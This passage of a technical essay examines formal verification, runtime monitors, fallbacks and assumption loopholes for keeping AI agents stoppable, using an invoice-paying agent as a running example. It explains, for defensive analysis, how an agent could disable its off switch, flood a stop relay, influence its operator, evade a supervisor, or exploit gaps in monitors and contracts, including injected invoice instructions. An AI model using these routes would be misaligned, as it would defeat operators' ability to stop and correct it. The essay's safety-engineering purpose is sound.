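Later bugs also lay outside the proof. *Simple, Light, Yet Formally Verified, Global Common Subexpression Elimination* (2021) mentions an instruction that CompCert printed incorrectly and two whose formal descriptions failed to say that they overwrite certain registers. For those two, the proof was valid but assumed a processor that behaves differently from the real one. Users can reduce this risk by using only the features the proof covers. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (2026) describes a nuclear safety system whose developers use CompCert but strictly avoid its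 unproved extensions.

The proof checker itself could be wrong. Monniaux and Boulmé cite an average of one critical bug a year in Coq, which checks CompCert's proof. They consider it highly unlikely that CompCert's developers would accidentally trigger such a bug in a way that hides a faulty translation from both readers and testers. The record supports this view, since mistakes in the connecting code and in the models have been far more common than false proofs. An assessor with limited time should therefore test the places where verified parts meet everything else. Fonseca and colleagues built tests for these places that detect 13 of the 16 bugs they found.

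### A correct proof that leaves something out

The attack on WPA2, then the usual security standard for Wi-Fi, exploited a step that an earlier proof had left out. A device and an access point exchange four messages to agree on an encryption key. Researchers had proved in 2005 that the key stays secret and that each side can confirm the other's identity. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens showed how to attack the exchange without violating either property:

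1. The access point sends the third message, and the device installs the key and replies.
2. The attacker blocks the reply, so the access point sends the third message again.
3. The device installs the same key a second time, which resets a counter used in encryption.
4. The device now encrypts new data with counter values it has already used, which can let the attacker decrypt some of it.

The proof was correct, but its model left out when a device installs the key. A model of a stop command can have the same gap if it contains only one "resume" message and one "stop" message, because it leaves out the case where the network delivers an old "resume" again after the stop.

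By contrast, the analysis of ACAS X, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, exposed possible faults in the design itself before the system entered service. ACAS X uses a large precomputed table to tell pilots when to climb or descend. In 2015, Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues proved which positions allow a given instruction to keep two aircraft apart, under stated assumptions about how the aircraft move. They compared these positions with the table from a version still in development and found cases where its advice conflicted with what they had proved.

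The theorem assumes that the pilot follows the instruction with at least a certain acceleration, and the researchers also considered pilots who react after a delay. For example, suppose another aircraft will arrive at the same height in 10 seconds, and the pilot has to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, reaching that rate with a quarter of the acceleration of gravity. A pilot who reacts at once gains about 210 feet, but one who reacts after 5 seconds gains only about 86 feet. The analysis can count a vertical separation of less than 100 feet as a near collision.

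Pilots may also do the opposite of what the system advises. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after one crew followed a controller's instruction to descend while an older collision-avoidance system was issuing an instruction to climb. A proof about the advice can't establish that pilots will follow it. That evidence has to come from training, clear rules about which instruction to follow, and simulator trials, much as it would for an operator who has to press a stop button.

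### Why no method can check every agent

It would be convenient to have a program that could examine any agent and report whether it will ever misbehave. Nayebi proves that no such program exists, by a reduction to the *halting problem*, the question of whether a given program ever finishes:

1. Suppose a checker could take any agent and any environment and always decide correctly whether the agent could ever violate corrigibility.
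2. Take any program P, and build an agent that runs P, does nothing in the meantime, and disables its off switch if P finishes.
3. This agent violates corrigibility exactly when P finishes.
4. The checker could therefore decide whether any program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this for all programs, so the checker can't exist.

He also shows that the barrier remains when both the checker and the agent can consult the records of an oversight protocol, such as a debate between AI systems.

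The theorem rules out a single method that always gives an answer for every agent. It still allows proofs that a particular agent is safe, and checkers that sometimes answer "don't know". Nayebi considers agents that attackers have rewritten, where nobody controls what the code looks like. He suggests restricting the kind of agent, accepting statistical guarantees, or relying on layers of detection and response, and he thinks people are unlikely to choose the first. For a stop module, though, restriction is normal engineering. The developers of seL4 gave it a strictly bounded stack and no dynamic memory of its own, which helps make it provable.

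A real computer has finite memory, so the halting problem is decidable for it. This is little help in practice, because even one kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states.

Limiting the question to a fixed number of steps removes the barrier. If the agent and its environment are both programs, a checker can run every possible sequence of events of that length and see whether any ends in a violation. This always gives an answer, but it may take too long. With ten possible events at each step, 20 steps allow 10²⁰ sequences, and checking a billion per second would take more than 3,000 years. A model with few states avoids this because the checker can treat all sequences that lead to the same state as one, so the invoice office's 9,680 combinations are easy to check.

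Nayebi makes the stronger claim that a fast randomised test can decide whether the probability of a violation within the fixed number of steps is exactly zero. In the earlier version of his paper, the test runs the agent repeatedly, adds noise to protect privacy, and reports "safe" if the estimated probability of a violation is below one quarter. An agent that disables its switch in 10 percent of runs would almost always pass, given enough samples. The test can distinguish agents that never misbehave from those that usually do, but not from those that rarely do.

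Even with more samples, testing can miss rare violations. For example, an agent might pick random values for 30 yes-or-no variables and disable its switch only if they solve a particular logic puzzle. If the puzzle has one solution, the agent misbehaves about once in a billion runs. A fast test that could always tell such an agent from a harmless one could also quickly determine whether any such puzzle has a solution, and no known method does that in polynomial time. The remaining options for rare violations are an exhaustive check, a proof that uses the agent's structure, or a statistical limit on the violation rate, such as 3/n after n runs without a violation.

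Every version of the finite check also needs a written description of the environment. For the invoice agent, this is a program that simulates the operator, the bank and everyone who might send an email. If the program leaves out a supplier whose invoice contains hidden instructions, the check can correctly report "safe" for the simulated environment, and the real agent can still disable its switch after deployment.

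## Monitoring assumptions and falling back in time

Nobody can describe in advance every supplier who will write to the invoice office, but a program can compare each invoice, as it arrives, with the description the proof assumes and raise an alarm if it doesn't fit. The monitor doesn't make the assumption true, and its alarm helps only if someone or something can still act on it.

### What a record can settle

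A monitor works from a record, usually partial, of what has happened so far. In *Runtime Verification*, Bollig (2026) allows three verdicts: the property is certain to hold whatever happens next, it is certain to fail, or the record is insufficient to decide. A single disconnection permanently refutes "the agent never disconnects its button", but no period of good behaviour proves it, because the agent could still disconnect the button later.

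Bollig calls a property *monitorable* if, whatever the record so far, some continuation would settle whether the property holds. "The agent never disconnects its button" is monitorable in this sense. *Monitoring Data Minimisation* (2018) gives "every request is acknowledged" as an example of a property that isn't. A missing acknowledgement may still arrive, and a later request may go unanswered, so no continuation ever settles the question.

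To protect a guarantee, an assumption has to pass a stricter test with three parts:

| Requirement | Assumption that fails it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The record shows whether it holds | The operator would have stopped this payment if she had read the contract | She didn't read it, so no record shows what she would have done |
| A finite record can refute it | The agent tries every action in every state infinitely often | An action that the agent has neglected for a year may still come |
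| The evidence comes early enough | No command deletes the production database | The first evidence is the deletion |

The claim about the operator compares what happened with what would have happened under different conditions. Researchers can monitor some properties that relate several runs of a system, but only if those runs take place. The office could show operators the contract for a random half of similar payments and compare how often they stop payments with and without it. This would estimate the average effect of showing the contract, but not what this operator would have done about this payment.

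Ordinary faults can be just as invisible. If a stop line carries a signal only when somebody presses the button, a cut line looks the same as an intact one. Sending a test signal every second reveals the cut within about a second, because the signal stops arriving. Bollig also describes systems in which every fault shows up eventually but with no upper limit on the delay. A monitor for such a system may detect a fault too late to be useful.

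As with shutdown requirements, adding a deadline to the exploration assumption lets engineers detect violations from a log. A fixed deadline would conflict with Orseau and Armstrong's theorem, which requires exploration to fade over time, but one that lengthens would not. For example, engineers could require the agent to try every action in every state between steps 1,000 and 2,000, again between 2,000 and 4,000, and so on. An agent that meets every deadline explores infinitely often.

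Observed errors can be evidence against an assumed error rate, though they can never disprove it. An operator who errs in 1 percent of cases has only about a 0.3 percent chance of making five or more errors in 100 answers. A monitor can therefore treat five errors in 100 answers as a reason to stop relying on the assumed 1 percent rate.

*Towards Partial Monitoring* (2021) points out that what a record can confirm or refute also depends on what engineers know about the system. For example, if they can assume that nothing restarts the agent once it is off, a record that ends with the agent off and its button still connected confirms that the agent never disconnects the button. *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (2026) notes that some properties are worth monitoring even though they fail the formal definitions of monitorability. One such property is "either the stop line passes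 its start-up test, or the operator answers infinitely many alarms". A passed test confirms this property immediately, but after a failed test, no record can confirm or refute it.

### From an assumption to a monitor

To build a monitor, engineers turn the assumption into a small machine that reads one event at a time. If the assumption is that the stop flag goes up within 1 second of a press, the machine waits for a press, starts a timer, and raises an alarm if the flag is still down when the timer reaches 1 second.

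The monitor may not have access to the events that the assumption describes. Sokolsky and colleagues had this problem with the programs that calculate the length of a journey. They built the monitor from each program's own code, replacing every instruction that reads a number with a step of the machine. They added limits by hand, such as a latitude between −90 and 90 and times that never decrease. But the contract describes the raw input, while the monitor checks only what the program receives from an input library, which may already have discarded the line breaks.

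Sokolsky and colleagues therefore verify the monitor before deployment. They model what the library does to the input and prove that any input that satisfies the contract passes without an alarm, so every alarm corresponds to a real violation.

The proof doesn't show the reverse, that every violation causes an alarm. If a new sensor adds altitudes, the misread numbers soon break a limit and cause many alarms. If the line breaks disappear, the numbers the program reads break no limit, so the monitor raises no alarm even though the distance is wrong. A count of the points at the end of the file would expose the error.

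An assessor needs evidence about both false alarms and missed violations. People stop responding to a monitor that raises many false alarms. The guarantee depends on the monitor not missing violations, because the theorem supports the claim only if the assumption holds whenever the monitor raises no alarm. Engineers can look for inputs that the monitor accepts but the contract forbids. Sokolsky and colleagues consider it harder to establish which of those inputs would do any harm.

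### Checking that reality still fits the model

*Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) notes that relabeling a verified model of a bouncing ball as a car does not make a car safer. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) presents a method for deriving monitors that check whether a system's behaviour still fits the model in the proof while the system runs.

The running example is a water tank that holds m litres and must not overflow. A controller measures the level x at least once every ε seconds and then sets the flow f, which is at most 1 litre per second in either direction. The proof requires the controller to choose a flow of at most (m − x)/ε, so that even a full interval at that rate cannot overfill the tank. With a 10-litre tank, a level of 9 litres and an interval of 2 seconds, the limit is 0.5 litres per second.

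The obvious monitor would check that the level is at most 10 litres, but its first alarm would come after the tank had overflowed. Mitsch and Platzer derive three others:

| Monitor | What it checks | In the tank |
|---|---|---|
| Controller monitor | Whether the verified model allows a command, before the system carries it out | It rejects an inflow of 1, because the limit is 0.5 |
| Model monitor | Whether the model can explain the change since the last measurement | An inflow of 0.5 for 2 seconds should have raised the level from 9 to 10 |
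| Prediction monitor | Whether a command stays safe if reality deviates from the model by a stated amount | If the real inflow can be 10 percent higher, 0.5 could lead to 10.1, so it rejects 0.5 |

The checks come from an attempted proof. A theorem prover tries to show that the model can lead from any earlier measurement to any later one. This is false in general, so the proof gets stuck, and the arithmetic conditions left unproved become the monitor. If the measurements satisfy those conditions at every step, the original theorem applies to that run. The conditions are fast to evaluate, and the monitor errs towards raising an alarm where rounding could affect the result.

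An exact model would cause constant alarms because real clocks drift and real sensors are imprecise, so designers have to include the expected errors in the model before they prove anything about it. If the sensor can be off by 0.1 litres, the controller has to treat a reading of 9 as 9.1 and limit the inflow to 0.45. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends the method to systems whose sensors show only part of the state.

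A safety guarantee requires some limit on how far the real system can deviate from the model. Mitsch and Platzer state that without one, nobody could guarantee what happens between two measurements. With such a limit, the chain of proof can extend to the program that runs on a robot, as Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) showed in *VeriPhy*. Safety then depends on whether the physical surroundings fit the model, which verified monitors check.

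Software such as the invoice agent is harder to monitor. The agent's three-state model assumes that disconnecting the button takes a full step. If the button went from live to bypassed within a minute of an hour-long step, a model monitor would detect the change only after the button had stopped working. To act earlier, engineers need a controller monitor that flags every command that could disconnect the button, and listing those commands is much harder than computing (m − x)/ε.

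### Learned components and uncertain assumptions

For the taxiing aircraft, Păsăreanu and colleagues used their assumption about the network's position estimates as a monitor. The monitor can detect a dangerous estimate without knowing the true position because the model contains the aircraft's starting position and the effect of every steering command. The estimates determine the commands, so they also determine where the modelled aircraft goes. A wrong estimate does no harm if it leads to an acceptable command, so the monitor allows it.

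The monitors were small. With the coarsest division of the taxiway, the monitor had 7 states and the model of the controller and aircraft had 99. With 101 position intervals, the monitor had 301 states and the model had 92,709, and the calculation took 82 seconds on a laptop.

Păsăreanu and colleagues then estimated the network's error rates from 11,108 images and put them into a probabilistic model. When the aircraft was well to one side of the taxiway, one version of the network placed it in the central band about 40 percent of the time. With the monitor, the modelled aircraft never left the taxiway or turned too far. But the monitor aborted the run whenever an estimate broke the assumption, and the probability of an abort approached 1 as runs got longer. A more accurate network only slowed this down, so the system would have been useless without a good fallback.

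Sometimes the observations give evidence about an assumption but don't establish whether it holds. For these cases, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, have each monitor report a *confidence*, an estimate of the probability that its assumption holds. They adjust the monitors on test data so that, for example, an assumption holds in about 80 percent of the cases where its monitor reports 80 percent. The simplest way to get the confidence that all the assumptions hold is to multiply the individual confidences.

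The tests used a car that has to get up a hill and an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline. Each had one monitor for an assumption about the vehicle's state and another for whether the measurements fitted the model. For the car, the average gap between the reported confidence and the actual frequency of safe outcomes was 0.29 and 0.24 for the separate monitors and 0.13 for the product of their confidences. For the underwater vehicle, the product's gap was 0.107, hardly better than the 0.111 of the better single monitor. In both systems, the product overstated the chance of safety by about 18 percentage points in the worst range of confidence. Squaring the product removed this overstatement for the underwater vehicle but hardly changed it for the car.

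Multiplying the two probabilities is correct only if the assumptions are independent. The error is small when both are nearly certain, but if each holds with probability 0.5, the product is 0.25, while the actual probability that both hold could be anywhere from 0 to 0.5.

Ruchkin and colleagues also prove that if the assumptions are sufficient for safety, the combined monitor overestimates the chance of safety by no more than it overestimates the chance that the assumptions hold. The system may also be safe when the assumptions fail, but that only makes the monitor's estimate of safety too low.

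### Contracts over an agent's tool calls

A language-model agent affects the world mainly through *tool calls*, which are requests to other software to send an email, run a command or make a payment. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) introduces ContrAgent, which checks each proposed call against a library of contracts before the tool runs. A contract might require an approval before any refund and limit refunds to 42 dollars. If the agent proposes a refund of 50 dollars, ContrAgent blocks it and reports the broken rule to the agent. The check doesn't use a language model, so the same record always produces the same verdict. A language model helps write the contracts, and people review them.

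On SOPBench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks in seven fields, they compared four set-ups with the same underlying model:

| Set-up | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks correctly blocked | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No written procedure | 91% | 32% | None |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.9 s |
| A second language model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.3 s |
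| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.14 s |

With a weaker model, putting the procedure in the prompt blocked only 45 percent of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still blocked 98 percent. For an assessor, the main attraction of a separate monitor is that evidence about it doesn't have to be gathered again for every new version of the agent.

Other tests by Xiao and colleagues show how much depends on the contracts. When they replayed recorded runs from 23 models, the same library caught about 75 percent of the unsafe ones. It missed the rest mostly because it had no rule for them. It wrongly flagged less than 1 percent of safe runs for 19 of the 23 models. In recorded attacks that hide instructions in a tool's output, contracts written without knowledge of the attacks reduced the success rate from 18 to 5.3 percent. In most of the attacks that still succeeded, the agent made no harmful tool call,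 so the contracts had nothing to block. ContrAgent grew out of software from Sponsio Labs, where two of the three researchers work.

Duties with no deadline are hard to enforce in practice, as they are in theory. An agent cannot violate "Send a confirmation after each refund" while the session lasts, because it could still send the confirmation later. ContrAgent therefore reminds the agent when the session ends and records a failure if the confirmation is still missing. If an agent ran for months in one session, this check would not happen until the session ended. ContrAgent also assumes that the surrounding software reports events faithfully, and an agent might be able to break that assumption.

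Other evidence is less encouraging. Dantas and colleagues consider run-time monitoring the most mature way to enforce rules on language-model agents, but say its guarantees cover only single steps or short stretches. They cite a study in which monitors blocked 94 percent of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 percent of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. That is far from ContrAgent's 90 and 98 percent, though the benchmarks differ. Dantas and colleagues give seven of the nine main claims in their review the lowest rating for certainty, so an assessor should measure both the share of unsafe actions blocked and the share of tasks completed safely and correctly on the system in question.

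### When the alarm comes too late

Suppose a monitor checks the stop line every 2 seconds and, to avoid false alarms, waits until three checks in a row have failed. Halting the agent then takes 1 second. In the worst case, the line fails just after a check:

1. The next check, the first to fail, comes almost 2 seconds later.
2. The two confirming checks take another 4 seconds.
3. The halt takes 1 second.

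The agent can therefore run for up to 7 seconds without a working stop line. In general, the worst delay is n × T + h, where n is the number of checks, T is the interval between them, and h is the time the halt takes. After 7 seconds, a payment that becomes irreversible after half a second can no longer be undone, and the agent could have made a dozen more.

Faster checks don't solve this, because even with continuous monitoring and no confirmations, the halt alone takes twice as long as the payment. Engineers have to shorten the halt, check before the action starts, or delay its effect. For example, the office could hold every payment in a queue for 10 seconds and let the fallback cancel the queued payments. Even a slow monitor could then protect an assumption that previously couldn't be monitored in time, though each payment would take 10 seconds longer.

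### When most alarms are false

The confirmations have a purpose. Suppose a monitor detects 99 percent of violations and raises a false alarm on 1 percent of the steps without one. These sound like good figures. If a violation occurs on 1 step in 10,000, then a million steps produce the following:

| | Steps | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Violation | 100 | 99 |
| No violation | 999,900 | 9,999 |

Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms, about 1 percent, are correct, so an operator who investigates each one will probably start to dismiss them. If each alarm stops the agent instead, the agent stops about once every 100 steps.

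Suppose the monitor instead takes three readings and raises an alarm only if all three show a violation. If the readings err independently, false alarms fall to one in a million steps, while detection falls only to 97 percent. A million steps then produce about 97 correct alarms and one false alarm. But if the readings are 2 seconds apart, the alarm comes 4 seconds later than with a single reading, and a violation that lasts less than 4 seconds goes undetected.

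It is also doubtful that successive readings are independent. If a loose cable causes a false reading, it will probably cause the next two as well, so the confirmations add delay without removing the false alarm. Reading three different sensors at the same moment would mean less delay and fewer false alarms, provided they don't share a cable.

A contract that checks for an exact event, such as a refund without an approval, has no random error rate of this kind. But if the contract is wrong, it produces the same error every time.

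### Switching while recovery is still possible

The *Simplex architecture* is a common way to organise a fallback. A complex, unverified controller runs the system in normal conditions, and a switch hands control to a simple, verified controller when a monitor raises an alarm. The proof then has to cover only the monitor, the switch and the simple controller. Mitsch and Platzer use their monitors in this arrangement.

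*Shielding* intervenes more narrowly. A shield checks each action the agent proposes and blocks or replaces unsafe ones, but leaves the agent in control. ContrAgent works this way. Păsăreanu and colleagues point out that their monitor checks the network's estimates, not the controller's actions, so it can catch an error one stage earlier than a shield. If the agent keeps learning under a shield, each replaced action is an interruption, and the training log has to record it as one.

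Either design has to intervene while the fallback can still succeed. The states in which it can are the *recoverable* states, and engineers can calculate them for a finite model by working backwards:

1. Mark every unsafe state.
2. Mark every state from which the system could enter a marked state at the next step even though the fallback is in control.
3. Repeat the second step until it adds nothing new. The unmarked states are recoverable.

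The monitor must then switch before the unverified controller can leave this set.

Suppose the fallback for the 10-litre tank closes the inlet valve, which takes 3 seconds, and water enters at up to 1 litre per second until the valve is shut. The fallback succeeds only if it starts at 7 litres or less. The monitor checks every 2 seconds, and up to 2 litres can flow in between checks, so it has to switch to the fallback whenever it finds more than 5 litres. Because the valve is slow and the checks are infrequent, the owner can use only half of the tank. Checking every half second would raise the limit to 6.5 litres.

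Stopping a software agent isn't safe from every state, though people often assume it is. If a coding agent is converting a company's database to a new format, stopping it before the conversion starts does no harm, but stopping it halfway leaves some records in each format, and the company's programs can read neither version completely. The off-switch game leaves out this problem because it gives "off" a value of exactly 0 however the agent comes to be off. If the database can undo an unfinished conversion, every intermediate state is recoverable, so adding that feature may be more valuable than improving the monitor.

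### What the fallback assumes

With a monitor and a fallback, the invoice office can claim that no payment finishes more than 2 seconds after a press only while the relay works, and that if the relay fails, the bank connection closes within 7 seconds. People who approve the system should see the claim about relay failure, because a press during those 7 seconds may do nothing.

The new claim rests on new assumptions. Mitsch and Platzer's guarantee that their fallback keeps the system safe holds only if reality stays within a stated distance of the model. Closing the inlet doesn't help if the valve has jammed, and a jammed valve may be what caused the alarm. More generally, the fallback must not depend on whatever has just failed. If a monitor detects that the network is down, a fallback that sends a stop command over the same network will fail too. A device beside the agent that cuts the power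 when messages stop arriving avoids this problem.

Fallbacks also run rarely, so their faults can stay hidden for years. Regular drills help expose them. If 300 independent drills pass without a failure, the 3/n rule puts the fallback's failure rate below about 1 percent, with 95 percent confidence. The drills should start from awkward states, such as a half-finished conversion, as well as from an idle system.

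Stopping the agent may be safe only for a limited time. An office can go without an invoice agent for a day, but after a month its suppliers may stop delivering. Somebody will then want to restart the agent, perhaps before anyone knows why the monitor raised the alarm.

A shield raises this problem at every step, because the agent can try again as soon as an action is blocked. Suppose the shield misses 1 percent of unsafe actions, and the agent's attempts differ enough for the misses to be independent. The probability that at least one of 100 unsafe attempts gets through is then 63 percent. The cited study in which agents found other unsafe routes suggests that this is a practical concern. Designers can limit the risk by counting blocked actions and stopping the agent after the third, which keeps the probability of a miss below 3 percent.

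## When the agent can make an assumption false

An agent can break an assumption, just as a cut line or a jammed valve can. In the invoice office, the payment program guarantees that no payment finishes more than 2 seconds after a press, assuming the relay raises the stop flag within 1 second. If the program sends so much traffic that the relay is late, the program can keep paying after a press without violating its contract.

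### The loophole in "if A, then G"

The statement "if A, then G" is false only when A holds and G does not. A system can therefore satisfy it by achieving G or by making A false. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a coach who promises the team's owners a win as long as no player is injured. The coach can keep the promise by winning or by injuring a player in the last few minutes.

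When a theorem is about a fixed agent, a false assumption only removes the guarantee. The loophole is more dangerous when a designer or a training process searches for behaviour that satisfies the implication, because the search may find behaviour that does so by making the assumption false. Suppose engineers train the payment program with a score that deducts points for a late payment only if the flag went up in time. Delaying the flag then avoids the deduction, so training can reinforce any behaviour that delays it.

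Bloem and colleagues compare several ways to score the four possible outcomes. Only the order of the numbers within a column matters:

| Outcome | Plain implication | Extra credit for G | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and G both hold | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| G holds, A fails | 1 | 2 | 0.75 |
| A holds, G fails | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Both fail | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Under the plain implication "if A, then G", an outcome where A and G both fail counts as full success. Giving extra credit for G helps only if the system can achieve G, because a system that can't will still score higher by making A false. In the last column, the worst outcome is the one where both fail.

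### A robot that wins by standing still

A *reactive synthesis* tool builds a controller automatically from a written specification. It treats the task as a game between the system and its environment, and looks for a strategy that satisfies "if A, then G" whatever the environment does. Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019), in *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, show how this goes wrong in a maze of six cells:

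| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper row | Robot's goal | Passage | Obstacle's goal |
| Lower row | Obstacle's goal and start | Passage | Robot's goal and start |

Walls separate the rows on the left and on the right, so the only way up or down is through the middle. The obstacle is a second robot, which moves by at most one cell in each round before the first robot does the same. Neither can enter an occupied cell. G requires the first robot to visit both of its corners again and again, and A is the assumption that the obstacle does the same with its own corners. Without A the task would be impossible, because the obstacle could stay in the passage forever.

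A sensible robot waits until the obstacle has gone up, moves into the middle, waits until the obstacle reaches its corner, and then crosses to its own. A widely used tool called slugs found a different strategy:

1. If the obstacle crosses to the upper row, the robot moves to the lower left corner and stays there forever.
2. If the obstacle doesn't set off at once, the robot moves into the passage and stays there forever.

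In both cases the obstacle can no longer keep visiting both of its corners, so assumption A is false. The strategy therefore satisfies the specification, even though the robot never reaches its upper goal.

Deadlines close some loopholes of this kind. In another example from Bloem and colleagues, the environment must keep sending requests but may not repeat one until the system grants it, and the system must grant each request at the next step. A system that never grants anything satisfies the plain implication, because after the first request the environment cannot follow both of its rules. Many tools therefore apply a stricter reading, similar to Abadi and Lamport's one-step rule, under which the first refusal counts as a violation. But if the specification says "eventually" instead of "at the next step", no single refusal violates it, so the loophole returns. The maze has the same weakness,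 since neither robot has a deadline.

### Checking for the loophole in advance

Maoz and Ringert (2016), in *On Well-Separation of GR(1) Specifications*, call a specification *non-well-separated* if a controller can satisfy it by preventing the environment from meeting the assumptions, without meeting the guarantees. Conner, Luzier and colleagues (2026), in *Realizability Is Not Enough*, build a test for this into their software for robot controllers. It resembles the vacuity test that replaces part of a requirement with something impossible:

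1. Keep the assumptions and remove all the system's duties.
2. Give the system a single goal that it can never reach.
3. Ask the synthesis tool whether the system can still win. If it can, it does so by making an assumption false.

The test exposes the fault in the maze because the robot can still win from the start. The obstacle either gets blocked or breaks its own assumption by staying in the passage. The software can also report a minimal set of assumptions that cause the problem. Conner and colleagues found that some controllers satisfied their whole specification and still entered cycles from which the robot could never reach its goal, so they recommend auditing every finished controller as well.

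Designers can instead use only assumptions that the environment can meet whatever the system does. *Optimal Assumptions for Synthesis* (2016) calls these *ensurable*. To check whether an assumption A is ensurable, designers swap the roles and use the tool to search for an environment that always achieves A. Majumdar and colleagues removed the loophole from their maze by letting the obstacle move two cells at a time and jump over the robot. The ordinary algorithm then produced a strategy that doesn't block the obstacle. But many useful assumptions fail this test. For example, an operator cannot be sure of stopping the invoice agent if the agent can disconnect her button.

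### Three stricter requirements

Chatterjee and Henzinger, in *Assume-Guarantee Synthesis*, construct both sides together. Given two processes with goals G₁ and G₂, they look for a pair that meets three conditions:

- With any permitted partner, the first process satisfies "if G₂, then G₁".
- With any permitted partner, the second satisfies "if G₁, then G₂".
- The two processes achieve both goals when they run together.

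The third condition excludes pairs that block each other. In the paper's example, two programs share a resource that only one may use at a time, and each must eventually get a turn. If the programs may cooperate without restriction, one possible solution gives the first program a turn only as long as the second keeps asking for one. If they are outright opponents, no solution exists. The three conditions lead to Peterson's protocol, a well-known algorithm for sharing a resource.

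The drawback is that some pairs of goals have no solution even though two processes could achieve them together. Bloem and colleagues' 2014 paper describes a process that has to send a signal again and again, but never twice in a row. Its partner has to repeat each signal one step later and must never stay silent for two steps in a row. Both succeed if the first process signals at every second step, but it is also free to signal at every third step, and then its partner fails. Human oversight is harder still, because the third condition covers only the pair that the tool constructs, and nobody can construct the human operator. With any other partner, the first process has to satisfy only the implication, so the loophole may return.

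Bloem, Ehlers and Könighofer (2015), in *Cooperative Reactive Synthesis*, rank controllers by how much they leave possible. Their example is an IT provider that promises to deal with every broken computer, either by delivering a new one or by getting the old one to work and adding free printing supplies. The contract assumes that traffic jams clear eventually and that a technician who can reach the customer eventually succeeds. But the provider can also block the road itself. All five of these behaviours satisfy the contract:

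| What the provider does | Promise to the customer | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks the road and does nothing else | Fails once a computer breaks | Cannot hold |
| Blocks the road but keeps sending supplies | Holds if the computer recovers by itself | Cannot hold |
| Sends a technician with supplies | Holds if the assumptions do | Can always still hold |
| Sends new computers and blocks the road | Always holds | Cannot hold |
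| Sends new computers and leaves the road clear | Always holds | Can always still hold |

The method finds the highest level that a controller can enforce, and the controller moves up during operation if the environment makes a higher level possible. Designers still have to choose between some levels, such as the third and fourth behaviours, neither of which is better in every respect. In the worst case, computing time grows doubly exponentially with the length of the specification, as it does in ordinary synthesis from the same logic.

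Majumdar and colleagues add one condition to the implication: after any finite sequence of moves, the environment must still have some way to meet its assumptions. Their algorithm finds the sensible strategy for the maze, but that strategy needs 46 states, while the blocking strategy needs 10. With 20 rows, the sensible strategy needs 5,799 states instead of 64 and takes 201 seconds to compute instead of 21. In *Kind Controllers and Fast Heuristics for Non-Well-Separated GR(1) Specifications*, Gorenstein, Maoz and Ringert also synthesise controllers that don't prevent any assumption from holding, even where they could.

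This condition concerns what the environment could still do, so an assessor has to examine the controller itself, not just a log of what the environment did. The condition can also be too weak, because it requires only one open route. If the obstacle had to return to the lower left to recharge before it could go to the upper right, the sensible robot would block it by waiting in the passage. Similarly, an agent that puts forty confirmation screens in front of its stop command meets the condition, because the operator still has a way to stop it.

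### A causal diagram of the invoice agent

The shutdown theorems make several assumptions that an agent's actions could affect, including that the button works, that the agent does not influence the operator's judgement, and that the reward record is accurate. Langlois and Everitt use *causal influence diagrams* to work out whether an agent could gain by changing such things. Each diagram has a node for every decision, reward and relevant fact about the world, with arrows from causes to effects.

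For the plain invoice agent, the arrows form three paths from its action to its reward:

| Assumption | Path |
|---|---|
| The button works | Action → button → stop → reward |
| The agent does not influence the operator | Action → what she sees → press → stop → reward |
| The reward record is accurate | Action → record → reward |

An agent can have an incentive to control something only if that thing lies on a path from the agent's action to its reward. All three assumptions lie on such paths. Carey's button-avoiding agent used the first path, and Holtman's lobbying agent used the second.

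Designers can remove an incentive by cutting an arrow:

- A circuit that no software can open or close removes the arrow from the action to the button. The agent can still gain by misleading the operator or by changing the record.
- An indifference payment makes a stop worth as much as continued work, which cuts the arrow from the stop to the reward and so breaks the first two paths. But it adds a new path, from the action through the estimate behind the payment to the reward. Holtman's agent used this path when it built a device that lowered the estimate.
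- A separate program that writes the record, and that the agent cannot alter, breaks the third path.

A path shows only that an incentive is possible. With γ at 0.4, the invoice agent leaves its button alone even though the first path exists. If the diagram is complete, a missing path rules the incentive out whatever the numbers are. But an engineer who doesn't know that the agent can reach the relay over the network will leave out that arrow and wrongly rule out the incentive.

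For an agent that learns, the diagram must show what the training algorithm optimises, which may differ from how the world works. Langlois and Everitt add a node for the rule by which a supervisor overrides the agent's actions. Training can teach an agent to evade this rule only if two paths lead from the rule to the same reward, one through the agent's policy and one that bypasses it. Where the paths meet shows what the agent would manipulate. If they meet before the path through the policy reaches any state of the world, the agent may shape its policy to look harmless to the supervisor. If they meet later, the agent may hide from the supervisor or disable the off switch beforehand.

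Evolution strategies allow both kinds of evasion, but Q-learning allows neither, because the diagram of the problem it solves has no arrow from the rule to the actions.

### Changes that nobody intends

An assumption can also become false because people adapt to the agent. Suppose the invoice agent prepares 20 payments a day at launch and 5 percent of them are wrong. The operator spends an hour a day checking them, or three minutes per payment, and misses one in ten of the wrong payments, which is about one every ten days.

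A year later the agent is ten times as accurate, so the office gives it 200 payments a day. The operator still has an hour to check them, which leaves 18 seconds per payment, and after months in which nearly everything was correct, she no longer expects to find a fault. If she now misses six of every ten wrong payments, six get past her every ten days, and the office is worse off even though the agent has improved. The assessor's measurement of her vigilance at launch no longer holds, although the agent has done nothing to mislead her.

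The invoices change as well. The office's logs date from a time when a clerk read every invoice. Once suppliers notice that the agent pays invoices with a certain layout without queries, both honest and dishonest suppliers will start using it. The agent will then see this layout far more often than the logs suggest, so an error rate measured on the logs can be much too low.

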